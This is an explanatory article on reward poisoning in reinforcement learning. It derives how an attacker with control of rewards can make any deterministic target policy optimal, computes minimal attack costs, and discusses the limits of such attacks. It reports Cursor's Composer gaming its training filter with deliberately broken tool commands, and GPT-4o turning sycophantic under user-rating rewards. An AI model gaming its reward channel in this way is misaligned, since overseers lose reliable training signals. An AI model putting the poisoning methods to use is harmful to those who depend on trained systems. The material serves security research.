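# Why full control over rewards makes any target policy reachable, and what this implies for the security of reinforcement learning systems

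## What a reward signal is and who can change it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, known as the learner or agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use this method to control robots, choose which videos to recommend, and train chatbots and coding assistants.

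A program that learns only from rewards has no other way to tell which behaviour is better, so a person who can change the rewards can change what it learns. Researchers call deliberate tampering of this kind reward poisoning. The behaviour the attacker wants the program to learn is called the target policy. In the standard mathematical setting, an attacker who can set every reward to any value can make any deterministic rule of behaviour the best one, and the learner will adopt it. This is not true for some learners. Where it is true, the learner cannot tell from the rewards alone that someone has tampered with them, so protection has to come from limiting who can change the rewards and from feedback sent through a separate channel.

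### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of a learner's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a very small MDP as an example. A machine has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". In either state, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0. The outcome of each action is certain, whereas in a larger problem "move" might succeed only nine times in ten.

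A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so this machine has four: always stay, always move, stay in A but move in B, and move in A but stay in B. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions instead, such as a 50% chance of moving in A.

To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time, using a discount factor, γ, to give later rewards less weight. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 after two steps. A machine that stays put forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

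The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Staying in A has a Q-value of 10. Moving from A gives no immediate reward and puts the machine in B, where the best action is again to stay. Staying in B also has a Q-value of 10, but the machine gets there one step later, so discounting reduces the Q-value of moving to 9. Staying and moving have the same Q-values in B as in A, so the best policy is always to stay.

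Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{x} P(x \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^*(x,b)$$

Here *R(s,a)* is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, *P(x | s,a)* is the probability that the action leads to state *x*, and *b* ranges over the actions available in *x*. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. For the two-state machine, the equation gives 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10 for staying and 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10 for moving.

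With a finite number of states and γ below 1, exactly one table of Q-values satisfies the equation. One way to find it is to start with zeros and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The values for (stay, move) then go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1.9, 0.9) and (2.71, 1.71), and approach (10, 9). Once the table is found, the best action in each state is the one with the largest entry.

The equation also links states, so changing a reward in one state can change the best action in another. Suppose only the reward for staying in B rose from 1 to 3. Staying in B would then be worth 30, and moving from A would be worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. Staying in A for one more step before moving would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. The best action in A would change from staying to moving even though both of A's rewards stayed the same, so someone checking those rewards for tampering would find nothing wrong.

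Few real problems can be solved exactly. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, estimates that solving the game's Bellman equation would take thousands of years. Practical learners approximate the solution, usually with a neural network instead of a table of values, so the exact theory is more a guide to their behavior than a guarantee of it.

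### The number that arrives

The learner that Ma and colleagues study uses a file of records, each listing a state, an action, a reward and the next state, for example "A, stay, 1, A". It averages the recorded rewards for each pair of state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the same file, and uses both estimates to solve the Bellman equation. The file doesn't include who chose the reward of 1 for staying or why, and if somebody changes it to 0, the learner uses 0 in its calculations.

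Designers can get the reward wrong even when there is no attacker. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The designer wants the robot to escape quickly, but escaping after ten thousand steps earns the same total reward as escaping after ten, so the robot shows no improvement.

The textbook places the computation of rewards outside the learner because rewards define the task, so the learner must not be able to change them at will. This boundary is a modelling convention that prevents the learner from changing the reward by definition, but doesn't restrict anyone else. The process that turns an action into a reward may involve sensors, human raters, grading programs, logs, and the code that connects them. Together these form the reward channel, which takes quite different forms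 across the systems of 2025 and 2026.

The reward often comes from a simulator, a program that stands in for the world and also computes the next state. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes simulated coding environments as the main way of training coding models such as Composer, from the code-editor company Cursor. In such environments, the reward can come from an automatic grader, such as a suite of tests that the code must pass, and an attacker can target the grader itself. The simulator may also come from someone other than the developer. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives training on an untrusted simulator as a practical case in which someone could tamper with the rewards.

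Recommender systems base their rewards on users' behaviour. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, list clicks, purchases and time spent on an item as examples. A more recent system, *HGenPush* (2026), chooses push notifications for a video app. Training on clicks alone had favoured clickbait, so its designers added rewards for what happens after the click. Each video watched in the session starts with a score of zero, and fixed rules adjust the score according to how the user behaved. This is more refined than counting clicks, but the reward still depends on what users do.

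For chat models, the reward often comes from human judgement. People rate or compare answers, but they are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their judgements and score most of the training answers. Training may combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards "from a variety of sources", whose relative weights shape the final behaviour. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger. No attacker was involved. The ratings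 measured what users liked at that moment, and training optimised for that rather than for what OpenAI had intended the ratings to measure.

Cursor's live training of Composer is a rare case in which the whole reward channel is visible. Software in the user's editor turns the user's reactions into data. Back-end pipelines carry the data to the training system, and reward code converts it into scores. The company then adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and can release a new version about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can learn to exploit weaknesses anywhere in this process. In one case, the pipeline discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. A filter that deletes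 records is therefore as much a part of the reward channel as the code that assigns the scores, though few people would think of it that way, and anyone with access to the filter has some control over what the model learns.

### Changing the policy or fooling it

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists rewards as one of five targets for an attacker, along with the environment and the learner's observations, actions and policy. The timing of an attack matters at least as much as its target.

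Ma and colleagues distinguish test-time attacks from their own subject with the example of a trained policy that plays the video game Pong from images of the screen. An attacker alters a few pixels so that the image matches a different state of the game, and the policy returns the action for that state, moving the paddle down when it should go up. The attack doesn't change the policy, which plays properly again when it receives true images.

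Reward poisoning happens earlier, during training, and changes the policy itself. The attacker needs no further access afterward, because the poisoned policy carries out the attacker's choice even on honest inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction between training and deployment for machine learning in general, using "poisoning" for attacks during training and "evasion" for false inputs to a deployed model. A backdoor combines the two. The attacker corrupts training so that the system misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, then supplies the trigger later.

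The line between training-time and test-time attacks is less clear in reinforcement learning than in the predictive models for which NIST drew it. Some learners never stop training, so their policies remain open to attack for as long as they are in use, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Composer, with its five-hour cycle, is close to this. Other systems adapt without any change to their weights. They take a running record of recent states, actions and rewards as input and adjust their behaviour to it, which researchers call in-context learning. The attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) corrupts these rewards at test time. It seems better to class this attack with poisoning, though, because the system still adapts its later behaviour to the false rewards.

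### Four questions about an attacker

Results on reward poisoning are easy to misread because the attacker's abilities differ from paper to paper. Answering four questions clarifies these differences, and security researchers call the answers a threat model.

1. Who can write to the reward channel?
2. How large may each change be?
3. How much change may the attacker make in total?
4. What does the attacker know of the learner and its world?

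Theoretical work tends to assume that the attacker has extensive access to the rewards. Ma and colleagues assume someone who can edit the entire file of rewards before learning starts. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who sits between the environment and the learner and can alter every reward. An ordinary user has far less access. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that compliments a user and learns from the mood of the reply. If a hostile user answers angrily, the system records a negative reward. That user controls the feedback on only one conversation, while a person who can change the grading code may control all the feedback. NIST lists control of source code, including third-party libraries, as a separate capability.

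The second and third questions need separate answers because the two kinds of cap stop different attacks. An attacker limited only in the size of each change can still make a million small ones, while a cap on the total may still allow one very large false reward. Zhang and colleagues use the first kind, letting the attacker raise or lower each reward by at most a fixed amount Δ. Many real channels have this kind of cap built in. For example, a thumbs-down counts the same however angry the user is.

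For the total, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the size of every change over all *T* episodes of training and all *H* steps in each:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| r_{h,t} - \hat r_{h,t} \right|$$

where *r* is the true reward and *r̂* the one the learner receives. This is the attack cost, and it has rival definitions. Ma and colleagues let the attacker choose the measure. Four changes of size 1 cost 4 if one adds them up, 2 if one takes the square root of the sum of squares, and 1 if only the largest change counts, so a bare figure for attack cost means little until one knows the measure. Zhang and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, the number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values do not yet favour the target policy. Other work limits how often the attacker may act: in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* the false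 rewards reach the learner in only a fraction of time steps.

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing beyond what normal use reveals, and recognizes cases in between. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work knows the MDP and the learning algorithm, reads the learner's current Q-values at every step, and lacks only the outcomes of future random events. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also test a black-box attacker, who first has to estimate the environment and then plans the attack using that estimate. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they make negative results stronger, because if an attacker who knows everything cannot force a policy within given limits, one who knows less cannot either.

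Under full control, the attacker can set every reward the learner receives to any value, with no limit on the number or size of the changes. This is the extreme answer to the first three questions, but it leaves the fourth open.

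## Two states and two actions: how changed rewards make any policy optimal

An attacker with full control over the rewards can make the target policy optimal without knowing which actions lead to which states. The same false rewards work in every finite MDP. The attacker gives the learner a reward of 1 whenever it takes the target action and 0 whenever it takes any other.

### Paying for the target action

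Write π† for the target policy, so that π†(s) is the one action it names in state *s*. The false rewards are

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi^{\dagger}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A learner that follows the target policy collects 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no step pays more than 1. The best achievable total is therefore 1/(1 − γ) from every state, and it makes no difference where an action leads. In the Bellman equation, the average over next states becomes an average of identical numbers, and the transition probabilities drop out:

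$$Q^*(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) = 1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q^*(s,a) = 0 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \ \text{ for any other } a$$

The margin is the difference between the target action's Q-value and that of the best other action, and here it is exactly 1 in every state. The two values are 10 and 9 when γ is 0.9, and 100 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Since the target action is strictly best in every state, no other policy ties with the target policy.

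Rewards other than 1 and 0 also work. If the reward for the target action is *c* higher than for the others, the margin is *c*. Adding the same constant to every reward raises all Q-values equally, so the margin doesn't change. Even a channel that carries only thumbs up and thumbs down would be enough, provided the attacker chooses every rating.

To be able to make any policy uniquely optimal, the attacker must be able to reward actions and not just states. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) shows this in a footnote, using a two-state machine like Ma and colleagues'. Suppose the reward depends only on which state the machine is in. Staying in A then beats moving only if A has a higher reward than B, and staying in B beats moving only if B has a higher reward than A. Both cannot hold, so "always stay" can tie for best but cannot be uniquely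 optimal. The same is true of "always move". Of the machine's four policies, only the two that go to one state and stay there can be uniquely optimal.

### From Q-values back to rewards

Ma and colleagues give a more general proof, showing that reward functions and tables of Q-values match one to one when the transition probabilities and γ are fixed.

One direction, that the Q-table is unique, has a short proof. If we apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any two tables, the rewards cancel in the difference, and the largest gap between the tables shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Two different tables cannot both satisfy the equation, because applying it would leave the gap between them unchanged. Because the gap shrinks, repeated application also converges to a solution from any starting table.

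The other direction takes only a rearrangement:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{x} P(x \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q(x,b)$$

An attacker can write down any Q-table in which the target action has the highest entry in every state, then calculate the rewards that produce it. Each reward takes one line of arithmetic because every other term in the equation is already known. Calculating Q-values from rewards takes more work because the unknown values appear on both sides of the equation.

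Ma and colleagues use the simplest such table, with a positive number ε for each target action and 0 for every other action. The formula then gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for any other. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, these are 0.1 and −0.9, which are the rewards of the first proof, each reduced by 0.9, so the two constructions differ only by a constant.

The general route lets the attacker choose among infinitely many Q-tables that give the target action the highest value. Each Q-table has its own reward function, so the attacker can look for the reward function closest to the true one. This search requires the learner's estimate of the transitions, even if that estimate is wrong, and Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker has it.

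They set the search up as an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises the total change to the recorded rewards, subject to the Bellman equation and to the condition that the target action lead by at least ε in every state. Without a fixed ε there would be no smallest change, because any positive lead would do and a smaller lead would always need slightly less change. Since the condition makes the target action best in every state, the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation is the target action's Q-value, and all the constraints become linear. The problem is then convex, so standard software finds the smallest change.

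### Reversing the two-state machine

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the learner has one record of each action in each state of the two-state machine, and the attacker wants the learner to always move. They require a margin of 1 and measure the size of the attack as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards.

The simplest attack swaps the rewards, so that staying pays 0 and moving pays 1. Starting from zeros, the learner's values for (stay, move) go through (0, 1), (0.9, 1.9) and (1.71, 2.71) and approach (9, 10), whereas under the true rewards they were (10, 9). Trained on the false records, the machine moves between A and B forever and earns nothing under the true rewards.

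Four rewards change by 1 each, so the attack cost is 2. Half of that cost comes from the margin. For a general ε, each reward has to move by (1 + ε)/2, which makes the cost 1 + ε. As ε approaches 0, the cost falls towards 1. At that limit, all four rewards equal 0.5 and the two actions tie.

Swapping rewards is not always the smallest change that works. Suppose the target is to move in A but stay in B. Swapping A's two rewards achieves this with a change of size √2, or about 1.41. A change of size 0.82 or so achieves the same margin by raising the reward for staying in B to about 1.54, lowering the reward for staying in A to about 0.40, and setting the reward for moving out of A to 0.06. This change is smaller because the states are linked. A learner that stays in B collects the increase there again at every later step, so even a modest increase makes moving from A to B more attractive.

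### How much the attack must cost

An attacker can put limits on the cost before solving anything. Ma and colleagues define a quantity Δ(ε) that measures how far the target policy is from winning on the clean data. In each state, take the Q-value of the best other action, subtract that of the target action and add ε; Δ(ε) is the largest result over all states, or 0 if none is positive. For the two-state machine it is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. Their theorem states that the cheapest attack satisfies

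$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\, n^{1/\alpha} \;\le\; \text{cost} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\, T^{1/\alpha}$$

where *T* is the number of records, *n* is the number of records for the rarest pair of state and action, and α selects the measure of cost: 1 for the sum of the changes, 2 for the root of the sum of squares and infinity for the largest change. Here *T* is 4, *n* is 1 and α is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The actual cost of 2 lies between them.

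To get the upper bound, Ma and colleagues raise the Q-value of every target action by Δ/2 and lower all the others by Δ/2, which is enough to give the target its margin in every state. They then convert the new Q-values into rewards and show that no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)Δ/2. On the two-state machine, this method changes the rewards from 10 and 9 to 9 and 10, which happens to be the smallest change that works. Each reward changes by 1, while the bound is 1.9.

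The lower bound comes from the state where the target action's Q-value is furthest below the best action's. To make the target action optimal there, either its Q-value must rise by at least Δ/2 or the other action's must fall by at least Δ/2. A change to a reward can count again at every later step, so it can shift a Q-value by up to 1/(1 − γ) times its own size. Some reward must therefore change by at least (1 − γ)Δ/2, which is 0.1 in the example.

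The bounds are loose, and they get looser for far-sighted learners: the ratio (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is 19 when γ is 0.9 and 199 when γ is 0.99. They are more useful for showing how the required changes grow with the size of the file. With a hundred copies of each of the four records, the attacker can again shift every reward by 1. The sum of the changes is then 400, the root of the sum of squares is 20, and the largest change is still 1. More data increases the first two measures, but it does not force the attacker to change any single reward by more.

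Such even shifts are always among the smallest attacks, because the learner averages the rewards for each state-action pair. An attacker who would rather change few records can lower one reward by 100 instead of lowering a hundred rewards by 1 each. The learner's average and the sum of the changes stay the same, but the square root of the sum of squared changes rises from 10 to 100.

### A longer route through a maze

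Ma and colleagues use mazes in the larger of their two kinds of test on tabular learners. In the first maze, the learner starts at cell S and can move left, right, up or down, staying where it is if it walks into a wall. It receives a reward of −1 for a white cell, −10 for a gray cell, and 2 for reaching the goal G, where it then remains and receives 0 forever. The attacker wants the learner to take a route through two gray cells instead of its best route, and to behave as before in all cells off the new route.

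With a margin of 0.1, the smallest successful attack has a size of about 2.64. By the same measure, the clean rewards have a size of 21.61. The attack makes the learner take the new route by raising rewards along it and lowering them along the old one. The changes are larger near the start, where they contribute more to the relevant Q-values.

The comparison with 21.61 is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding 100 to every reward in the maze wouldn't change the ranking of policies or the size of the reward changes the attack needs, but it would make the clean rewards much larger, so the attack would look small by comparison. Δ(ε) is a better measure to compare against because it depends only on differences between actions.

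When the attacker minimises the plain sum of the changes, only one reward in the maze changes. The action "up" at the goal now earns a reward of 3.27 instead of 0. The learner can keep choosing "up" there forever, and if γ is 0.9, as in the two-state example, these rewards are worth 32.7 on arrival. The rewards along both routes keep their true values, but discounting makes it worthwhile to reach the goal early, even if that means crossing two gray cells.

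A second maze has two goals, a nearer one with a reward of 1 and a farther one with a reward of 2, and each step subtracts 1. Under the clean rewards, the learner goes to the nearer goal. Sending it to the farther one requires changing the rewards by only 0.38, compared with a size of 11.09 for the clean rewards, presumably because the two routes were already close in value. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes instead alters 12 of the 124 rewards.

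### Changed rewards that leave the policy alone

Engineers change rewards too, for honest reasons. A learner that gets nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to find it, so they add small rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Arbitrary additions can distract the learner from its task. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that cannot, which Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds to every transition from *s* to *s′* the reward

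$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When a learner starts in *s* and moves through any series of states, the first step adds γΦ of the second state, and the second step subtracts the same amount after discounting. All later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(*s*), which depends on the starting state and not on the learner's actions. Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount, so the margins don't change.

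Ma and colleagues try this on the two-state machine, using the value of the best policy, 10, as the potential of both states. Each transition then gains 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Here are the shaped rewards next to the true ones, the swapped ones and those from the existence proof with ε at 1:

| Rewards in the file | Staying pays | Moving pays | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
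| True | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Existence proof | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.69 |
| Shaped | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Shaping and swapping each change the same four rewards by 1, but swapping reverses the policy while shaping has no effect on it. A defender who measured only the size of the changes could not tell the two apart, and would also need to check whether the changes favour one action over another in the same state.

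Shaping does affect how learning proceeds. In Ma and colleagues' example, the learner reaches its final values after one iteration. Wiewiora explains such effects by proving that a Q-learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values higher by Φ, so shaping amounts to changing the learner's starting guess. In tasks with a distant goal, initial values that are too low can make search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Someone able to make only changes of this form could therefore slow a learner down badly but couldn't give it a new optimal policy.

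### Changing where actions lead

An attacker who controls a simulator might change the transitions instead of the rewards. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, compare the two kinds of attack on learners that maximise their undiscounted average reward per step. They prove that an attack on rewards is always feasible in this setting too, but an attack on transitions may not be. If every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies have the same average reward whatever the transitions are, so changing them cannot favour the target policy.

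The two-state machine is also immune, even though its rewards differ. Its true rewards are the ones the first proof assigns when the target is "always stay", so staying keeps its margin of 1 under any transition probabilities.

When an attack on transitions works, it makes the other actions worse by sending the learner towards the state with the lowest value. Rakhsha and colleagues show that this succeeds if the target action starts with enough of an advantage, either in its immediate reward or in the states it leads to. In their simulation, four states lie in a row, the actions are "left" and "right", and the target policy is to go right everywhere. An action succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise lands the learner in a random state. The target policy must beat every other policy's average reward by a set margin, which they vary from 0 to 1. Attacks on rewards succeed at every margin,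 though larger margins require larger changes to the rewards, while attacks on transitions become infeasible above 0.85.

Attacks on transitions are also harder to compute than attacks on rewards. Finding the best attack on rewards is a convex problem that takes about a hundredth of a second to solve with four states and under a second with a hundred. For transitions the problem is not convex in general, and the approximate method that Rakhsha and colleagues use takes about 3.3 seconds with four states and 157 seconds with a hundred. To check that the target policy is optimal, both searches need to compare it only with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With a hundred states and two actions, there are a hundred of these, out of about 10³⁰ policies in total.

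An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), covers discounted rewards and lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, which reduces the amount of change needed. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents a backdoor attack that changes only transitions and still comes with guarantees, on the assumption that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy.

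### Gold stars and discounts

The phrase "policy teaching" in both of those titles is older than the work on attacks and had a benign meaning in 2008. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes a teacher who hands out gold stars for solved problems, parents who allow more television if a child comes home after school, and a shop that offers discounts. Each wants someone else to behave differently but can only add incentives to whatever that person already cares about.

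The model is an MDP in which the person maximises the sum of their own reward and the incentive. A linear program finds the cheapest incentives that lead the person to follow a given target policy. Zhang and Parkes require this policy to be better than the others by a small margin, so that the person does not choose a tied alternative. Ma and colleagues' attack has the same components, and they note that teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent. However, Zhang and Parkes forbid punishments and cap the total spending, whereas an attacker with full control has neither limit and can cancel the original rewards entirely.

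These limits make teaching difficult. If the teacher has no fixed target and wants to induce the most valuable behaviour with a limited supply of gold stars, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known that solves every case. Zhang and Parkes prove this with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Each item becomes a behaviour, with its weight as the number of gold stars needed to induce it and its value as the benefit. The weight limit becomes the supply of gold stars.

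Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, continue this line of work with examples such as a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for passing an advertiser's shop. They call a policy implementable under a budget if some set of bonuses within that budget makes it optimal. In one of their examples, the agent's best path is worth 8 to it and the path the other party wants it to take is worth 7. A budget of 1 is enough, but only because it makes the two paths tie and the model breaks ties in favour of whoever pays the bonus. A budget of one half is too small. The budget is the only limit on which deterministic policies are implementable in this setting, since with unlimited funds the other party could make any of them optimal by paying for each of its actions.

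### What the learner still has to do

Both proofs show that the target policy is the unique optimum of the MDP with the false rewards, by a margin the attacker can choose. They don't cover whether a learner reaches that optimum.

Ma and colleagues' learner solves its estimated MDP exactly. Zhang and Parkes likewise assume an agent that can plan, and call this assumption "quite fundamental" to their work. A learner that only approximates its Q-values may not learn the target policy, though the margin gives some protection. If every estimate is off by less than half the margin, the target action still has the highest estimate. An attacker can widen the margin with larger rewards, but these may also increase the errors, so a wider margin doesn't guarantee success.

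The learner also needs experience of every action in every state. Ma and colleagues require at least one record of each state-action pair, because without one the learner can't estimate the action's reward or the state it leads to. Editing rewards can't add a missing record. If the two-state machine's file had no record of moving from A, the attacker would have no reward to edit for that action. A learner that gathers its own data has to try the target action at least once before an attacker can reward it for doing so.

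Finally, the learner must be able to represent the target policy. A table with a separate entry for each state and action can represent any deterministic policy, but many learners are more restricted, including a vehicle controller that Ma and colleagues attack in the same paper.

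## A vehicle controller and other learners that cannot be taught every policy

Ma and colleagues also attack a learner that cannot adopt some policies, whatever the rewards. It controls a simulated vehicle using a formula with a few adjustable numbers instead of a table with an entry for each state and action. This design, called a linear-quadratic regulator, assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus some noise, and that every step has a cost made up mostly of squared terms. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so the learner tries to keep it low.

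From its file of records the learner estimates how the vehicle moves, and then fits this cost function to the rewards:

$$L(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^{\top} Q s + q^{\top} s + a^{\top} R a + c$$

The matrix *Q* (unrelated to Q-values) sets the penalty for states far from zero, *R* sets the penalty for large actions, *q* shifts the point where the cost is lowest, and *c* is a constant. The learner considers only cost functions in which the squared state terms are never negative and larger actions always increase the cost.

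For any such cost, the best policy has the form *a* = *Ks* + *k*, a response proportional to the state plus a constant. This form rules out a target such as "brake hard above a certain speed and otherwise do nothing". Many linear policies are also ruled out, because *K* and *k* have to be optimal for some cost that the learner can fit. Ma and colleagues therefore have the attacker choose a cost function of the permitted kind, compute its best policy and use that as the target.

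### Sending the vehicle to the wrong place

The vehicle's state is its position and velocity in two dimensions, and its action is a force applied for a tenth of a second. The true cost rises with speed, force and distance from the origin, so a well-trained controller drives the vehicle to the origin and stops it there. The training data come from applying random forces for 400 time steps, starting at the point (1, 1).

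The attacker wants the vehicle to stop at (0, 1) instead, so it takes the true cost, moves the centre to that point and solves for the best policy. The gains in *K* barely differ from those of the clean policy, but the constant push in the vertical direction rises from about 0 to 1.35. The vertical gain is −1.35, so at a height of 1 it cancels the push and the vehicle comes to rest.

Trained on the poisoned file, the learner adopts exactly this policy. The attack's size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, is 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the clean rewards. The typical change to a reward is about 0.04. As with the maze, the comparison with the clean rewards makes the attack look more impressive than it is.

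There is better evidence that the attack needs only small changes to the rewards. An attacker who wrote the rewards of its own cost function into the file would change each recorded reward by the vehicle's height minus one half, and the first three records alone would bring the size of the change above 0.73. A smaller change is enough because one linear policy can be optimal for many different quadratic cost functions, as *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) also points out. The attacker can pick the one whose rewards are closest to those recorded.

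### Why no reward teaches the controller to run away from zero

A one-dimensional case shows which linear policies are out of reach. Let the state *s* be a position on a line and the action *u* a movement along it, so that *s′* = *s* + *u*. The learner fits a cost of *ws*² + *ru*², with *w* at least 0 and *r* above 0. (A linear term would add a constant push but leave the slope of the policy alone.)

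Write *Xs*² for the lowest total discounted cost that the learner can achieve from *s*. *X* cannot be negative, because no step has a negative cost. The learner chooses *u* to minimise the cost of moving plus the discounted cost from the next position, *ru*² + γ*X*(*s* + *u*)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = Ks, \qquad K = -\frac{\gamma X}{r + \gamma X}$$

*K* is therefore greater than −1 and at most 0, and each value in that range results from some choice of *w* and *r*. The controller either stays where it is or covers part of the distance to zero. It can't learn *u* = 0.5*s*, which would take it from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, because it would be penalized for the effort of moving to states whose own penalty is no lower. It also can't learn *u* = −1.5*s*, which overshoots zero.

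Suppose an attacker tries anyway and gives a reward of −(*u* − 0.5*s*)², which is highest at the target action, *u* = 0.5*s*. This expands to −*u*² + *us* − 0.25*s*², but the learner's formula has no term for the product *us*. If the training actions were random and as often positive as negative, the product averages out of the fit, given enough data, and the learner is left with −*u*² − 0.25*s*². With γ at 0.9, it then adopts a policy of about *u* = −0.35*s*, which moves *s* towards zero, whereas the target policy would move it away.

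A learner whose formula included the product of *s* and *u*, known as a cross term, would fit these rewards perfectly. The cost is zero when *u* = 0.5*s* and positive otherwise, so the target would be the unique best policy. The vehicle controller's cost model lacks this term, so no choice of rewards can teach it the target policy.

Long before work on reward poisoning, Kalman (1964) asked in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* which costs, if any, make a given control law optimal. He called this the inverse problem of optimal control. His answer for systems with a single control variable uses the return difference, which an engineer can measure by cutting the feedback loop, sending in a signal and subtracting the signal that returns. A stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the magnitude of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency, meaning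 the feedback never amplifies a disturbance.

Eight years later, Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear feedback law is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include a cross term. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that for laws that bring the state to zero, this cost can also be positive everywhere except at zero. Their result covers *u* = −1.5*s*, which moves the state to the opposite side of zero at each step and halves its distance from zero.

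It does not cover *u* = 0.5*s*, for which even a cross term may not be enough. Many solvers return only controllers that bring the state to zero. Given the cost (*u* − 0.5*s*)² without discounting, such a solver returns *u* = −*s*/3. Zanon and Bemporad warn engineers about this with their own example, in which the requested law is *u* = 2*s* and the solver returns roughly *u* = 0.09*s*. So whether an attacker can teach a runaway policy may depend on a solver setting unrelated to rewards.

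### A straight line over three actions

The same kind of obstacle appears in a simpler learner. Suppose it has three actions, steer left, go straight and steer right, numbered −1, 0 and 1, and it estimates their values in a given state by fitting a straight line. The estimate for going straight is then always the average of the other two, so the learner can never strictly prefer it, though all three actions tie if the line is flat.

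The attack that works on every finite table gives a reward of 1 for going straight and 0 for steering. When each action has the same number of records, this learner fits a flat line at one third to those rewards. Larger rewards raise the line but leave it flat. The attacker could succeed if the learner's formula had a squared term or a separate entry for each action. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a general test of which attacks are possible against learners in linear MDPs, where values are linear in features of the state and action.

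### Policies that no ordinary reward singles out

Some policies cannot be taught even to a learner with a complete table and a perfect solver, because of the form of the reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Full control over such rewards can make any deterministic policy uniquely optimal, but the proof doesn't extend to stochastic policies.

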